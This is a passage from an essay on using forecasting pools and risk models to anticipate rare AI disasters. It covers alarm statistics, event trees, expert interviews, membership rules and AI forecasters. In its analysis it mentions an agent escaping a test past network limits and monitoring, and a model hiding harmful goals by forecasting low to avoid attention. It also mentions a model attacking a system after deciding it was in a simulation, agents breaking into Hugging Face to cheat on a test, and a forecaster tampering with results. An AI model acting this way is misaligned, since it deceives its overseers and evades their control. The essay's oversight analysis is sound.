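A pool could be useful even if nobody trusts its probabilities, provided its forecasts rise more often before disasters than in quiet years. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, and the developer treats a tripling of the forecast as an alarm. The alarm sounds before 80% of disasters and in 5% of the years without one.

In 100,000 such years there would be 100 disasters, 80 of them with an alarm. There would also be 99,900 quiet years, 4,995 of them with an alarm. So 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or about 1 in 63, would come before a disaster. The risk after an alarm is therefore about 1.6%, sixteen times the usual 0.1%. If there is no alarm all year, the risk falls to about 0.02%.

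These results depend on the starting risk, which the pool can't measure well:

| Yearly risk | Risk after an alarm | Risk without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |

The developer can learn the 5% false-alarm rate from experience, but the 80% chance of an alarm before a disaster is a guess, because nobody can watch how the pool behaves before a hundred disasters. If the alarm sounded before only 20% of them, it would raise a 0.1% risk to just 0.4%. The developer could get some evidence by checking whether the forecast rose before smaller incidents.

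Watching more hazards also produces more false alarms. With 20 separate contracts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, at least one would give a false alarm in 64% of years. Managers who see alarms that often but never a disaster will stop paying attention, and they already have many reasons to ignore pools.

The developer can decide whether to take a precaution by comparing its cost with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 billion and the precaution would halve the risk. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the precaution is worth up to about $8 million after an alarm and about $100,000 without one. If the yearly risk is only 0.01%, it is worth up to about $800,000 after an alarm and about $10,000 without one. At either level of risk, a $500,000 precaution is therefore worth taking only after an alarm.

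Many useful precautions cost less than $8 million. The developer can ask the people who raised their forecasts what they have seen, repeat a failed test, or have staff read the agents' recent records. It can also cut the agents' internet access for a few days during these checks. Delaying a major release by a month could cost far more than $8 million, so the alarm alone wouldn't justify a delay, but a problem found during the checks might. When the risk is a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, a longer delay could also be worthwhile, because the loss would be far larger than $1 billion.

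A company could make this routine under the European code. Signatories run quick model tests at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as a given amount of training, and a company could add a rise in the pool's forecast to its list. As with the bank's backup system, the company would do better not to announce exactly how large a rise triggers a test.

### Event trees, interviews and risk models

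Engineers were estimating the chance of rare disasters long before anyone tried to do it with a pool. For nuclear plants they use event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branch at each safety system, which either works or fails. They estimate how often each system fails, mostly from records of pumps, valves and generators, and multiply along the branches to estimate how often the reactor's core would melt.

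The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used this method to estimate one core melt in about 20,000 years of operation per reactor. Power reactors around the world have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 4,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the study covered only two American designs and a single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. But the tsunami also shows a common weakness of event trees. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safety systems gives far too low an estimate if one cause can disable several of them at once.

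An AI developer could draw a similar tree for an agent that tries to break out of a test. The agent escapes only if it gets past the limits on its network access, the monitoring misses it, and the security team fails to stop it. The developer can measure some of these failure rates by staging escape attempts.

An organisation's staff may know when a safeguard isn't working at all, and a pool could bring this out. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests in tests but is switched off for 1% of them in practice, about 2% will get through, twice the event tree's figure. The organisation could ask its pool whether an audit this year will find a safeguard that has been off for more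 than a week. The question will settle in months.

Nuclear regulators also study malfunctions that didn't become disasters. The commission calculates how likely each one was to have ended in core damage, and counts it as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million. After every incident, an AI developer's pool could similarly estimate how likely it was to have caused serious harm. If members gave four incidents in a year chances of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, the expected number of cases of serious harm would be 0.085 for that year, or about one every twelve years at that rate. These estimates would still be judgements, but about incidents that members could examine in detail.

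Where there are no failure records, engineers and scientists often use structured expert interviews. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, each expert gives low, middle and high estimates for several quantities. The interviewers know, or will soon learn, the true values of some of these quantities. They give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. Volcanologists used this method to advise the authorities during the eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995.

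An interviewer can ask experts to explain their answers and notice when they have misunderstood a question, which is hard to do in a market. But interviews take a lot of time, so organisations don't repeat them often. An organisation can use a pool to track the experts' views between interviews, and members' results on ordinary questions can help it choose whom to interview. Those results are less useful for identifying who is good at judging very small probabilities.

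Quantitative models of AI risk combine these methods. For example, the non-profit SaferAI has published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that split the harm into the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. If 100 groups each make five attempts a year and 1% of attempts succeed, there are five successful attacks a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate, there are 40. Someone who guessed the total directly could easily miss this eightfold rise, because each factor only doubled.

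Many of the numbers in such models come from expert judgement, and they soon go out of date as AI improves. A pool could update them every month and forecast figures that would help to choose between versions of a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the FBI to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The actual figure will be available in 2027, but fraud can rise for many reasons other than AI.

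### Who should belong, and under what rules

Google staff were too optimistic about their own projects, so a pool on a company's own accidents needs members whose careers don't depend on the answer. AI companies may be different, because some of their employees openly fear what they are building. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two current employees publicly backed some of what he said (Fortune, 2026). But the same people may worry about AI in general and still trust their own team's safeguards, so the organisers can't assume that staff bias is always in the same direction.

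The safest approach is to recruit both staff and outsiders and report their median forecasts separately. If staff say 0.1% and outsiders say 2%, the staff may know about safeguards that the outsiders haven't seen, or they may overrate their own work. The organisers can show the outsiders how the safeguards work and ask them again. If the outsiders still say 2%, it becomes more likely that the staff are overconfident.

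METR's review shows that a developer can give outsiders this kind of access. Anthropic shared unpublished documents with a small METR team, which could discuss them with Anthropic's staff. In return, Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, though it didn't. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive details, and outside forecasters should ask for the same.

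Choosing good forecasters matters at least as much as balancing the membership. In their report for Upstart, Yagudin and colleagues note that people must forecast on at least 100 questions and pass a three-month trial to become superforecasters, and that identifying talented forecasters gave the largest gain in accuracy in the superforecasting research. A company has far fewer candidates, but it could run a pool on ordinary questions for six months and invite the best forecasters to join the disaster pool. It could also invite the engineers who know the systems best, whatever their scores.

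Yagudin and colleagues also cite a review of experiments which found that markets are much better at combining public information than private information. This is a serious problem for an internal pool, whose main advantage is that its members know things the public doesn't. The organisers can reduce it by asking members to add a sentence or two of evidence to every forecast. For example, an engineer could write that a monitoring test failed last week, which her forecast alone wouldn't reveal.

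Members will give written evidence only if it is safe to do so. Cowgill thought anonymity made Google's market honest, and told ITBusiness.ca that it was "a conversation that's happening without politics". An outside body could remove identifying details from the evidence, as NASA's aviation reporting system does. When it questions members, it should include some who gave low forecasts. If organisers question only the worried members, as Anthropic did in its survey, people will learn that they can avoid questions by giving a low forecast.

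For rare events, the organisers should use a prediction poll. Trials have found that well-run polls are about as accurate as markets, and polls don't tie up members' points. An internal market is a reasonable choice for precursors that happen often, because its prices can react quickly to news. Either way, members need a scale that separates very small probabilities. It could be a list of odds, each about a third as likely as the last, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 30, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million.

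A pool like this takes little staff time. If 40 members each answer 20 questions a quarter and spend 15 minutes on each, they use 800 hours a year, about half of one full-time job, plus the time it takes to write and settle the questions. But Yagudin and colleagues warn that companies may drop a method that improves decisions by 20%, because nobody notices an improvement of that size. Companies would find it even harder to notice that a pool had helped them avoid a disaster.

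### AI systems as members

Some forecasters think AI systems will make pools of people unnecessary. FutureSearch, the company Dan Schwarz now runs, put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that the AI forecasters did better than most human traders, even with models that people now consider weak.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with people. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Since forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, an organisation that sets up a pool now should assume that the best systems are about as good as its best members on ordinary questions, and possibly better.

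AI systems would avoid some of the practical problems of forecasting rare events, such as people's boredom with questions that nearly always settle as no and their dislike of losing 99 bets out of 100. They can also update thousands of forecasts every day. A company could test them on thousands of public questions about unlikely events elsewhere, such as whether a particular factory will have a fire this year. One company would need 37 years to settle 2,995 accident questions of its own, but an AI system could forecast that many public ones in a day, and the results would be known a year later. The test would show whether the system's 0.1% forecasts are roughly right for fires, which no one can show for most human forecasters. The system might still be much worse at forecasting AI accidents.

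Testing on past events would be faster still, but it is less reliable because the model may have read about the outcome during training.

Running one AI system many times adds little to a pool, because its answers tend to be wrong in the same way. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Fifty runs of one model with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten engineers with a correlation of 0.3 to 2.7. If the organisers pool all 60 answers, and the AI runs give 0.1% while the engineers give 2%, the median will be 0.1%. It would be better to treat all the runs of one model as a single member. Models from different developers should together count for a little more than one member, but they are trained on much of the same text and may make the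 same mistakes.

An AI system's forecasts of AI disasters may also be misleading because the system may be part of the danger. Suppose a company fears that its newest model is hiding harmful goals and asks it for a forecast. A safe model would probably give a low forecast because it sees little danger, and a dangerous one might do the same to avoid attention. If both are equally likely to do so, a low forecast is no evidence of which one the company has.

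A model can also be sincerely wrong about its situation. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic's Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself it was in a simulation. If asked beforehand whether it would ever attack a real system, it could have honestly answered no.

The company can reduce these problems by using another developer's model, or an older one that it has studied for longer. It can also describe the system without naming it, then add the name and check whether the forecast changes. Training may have taught a model to sound reassuring about its own developer or worried about AI in general, and this comparison might reveal either habit. The AI forecasters should also have no way to change the pool's records or settle its questions. The agents that broke into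 Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and a forecaster scored on its accuracy has a similar reason to tamper with the results.
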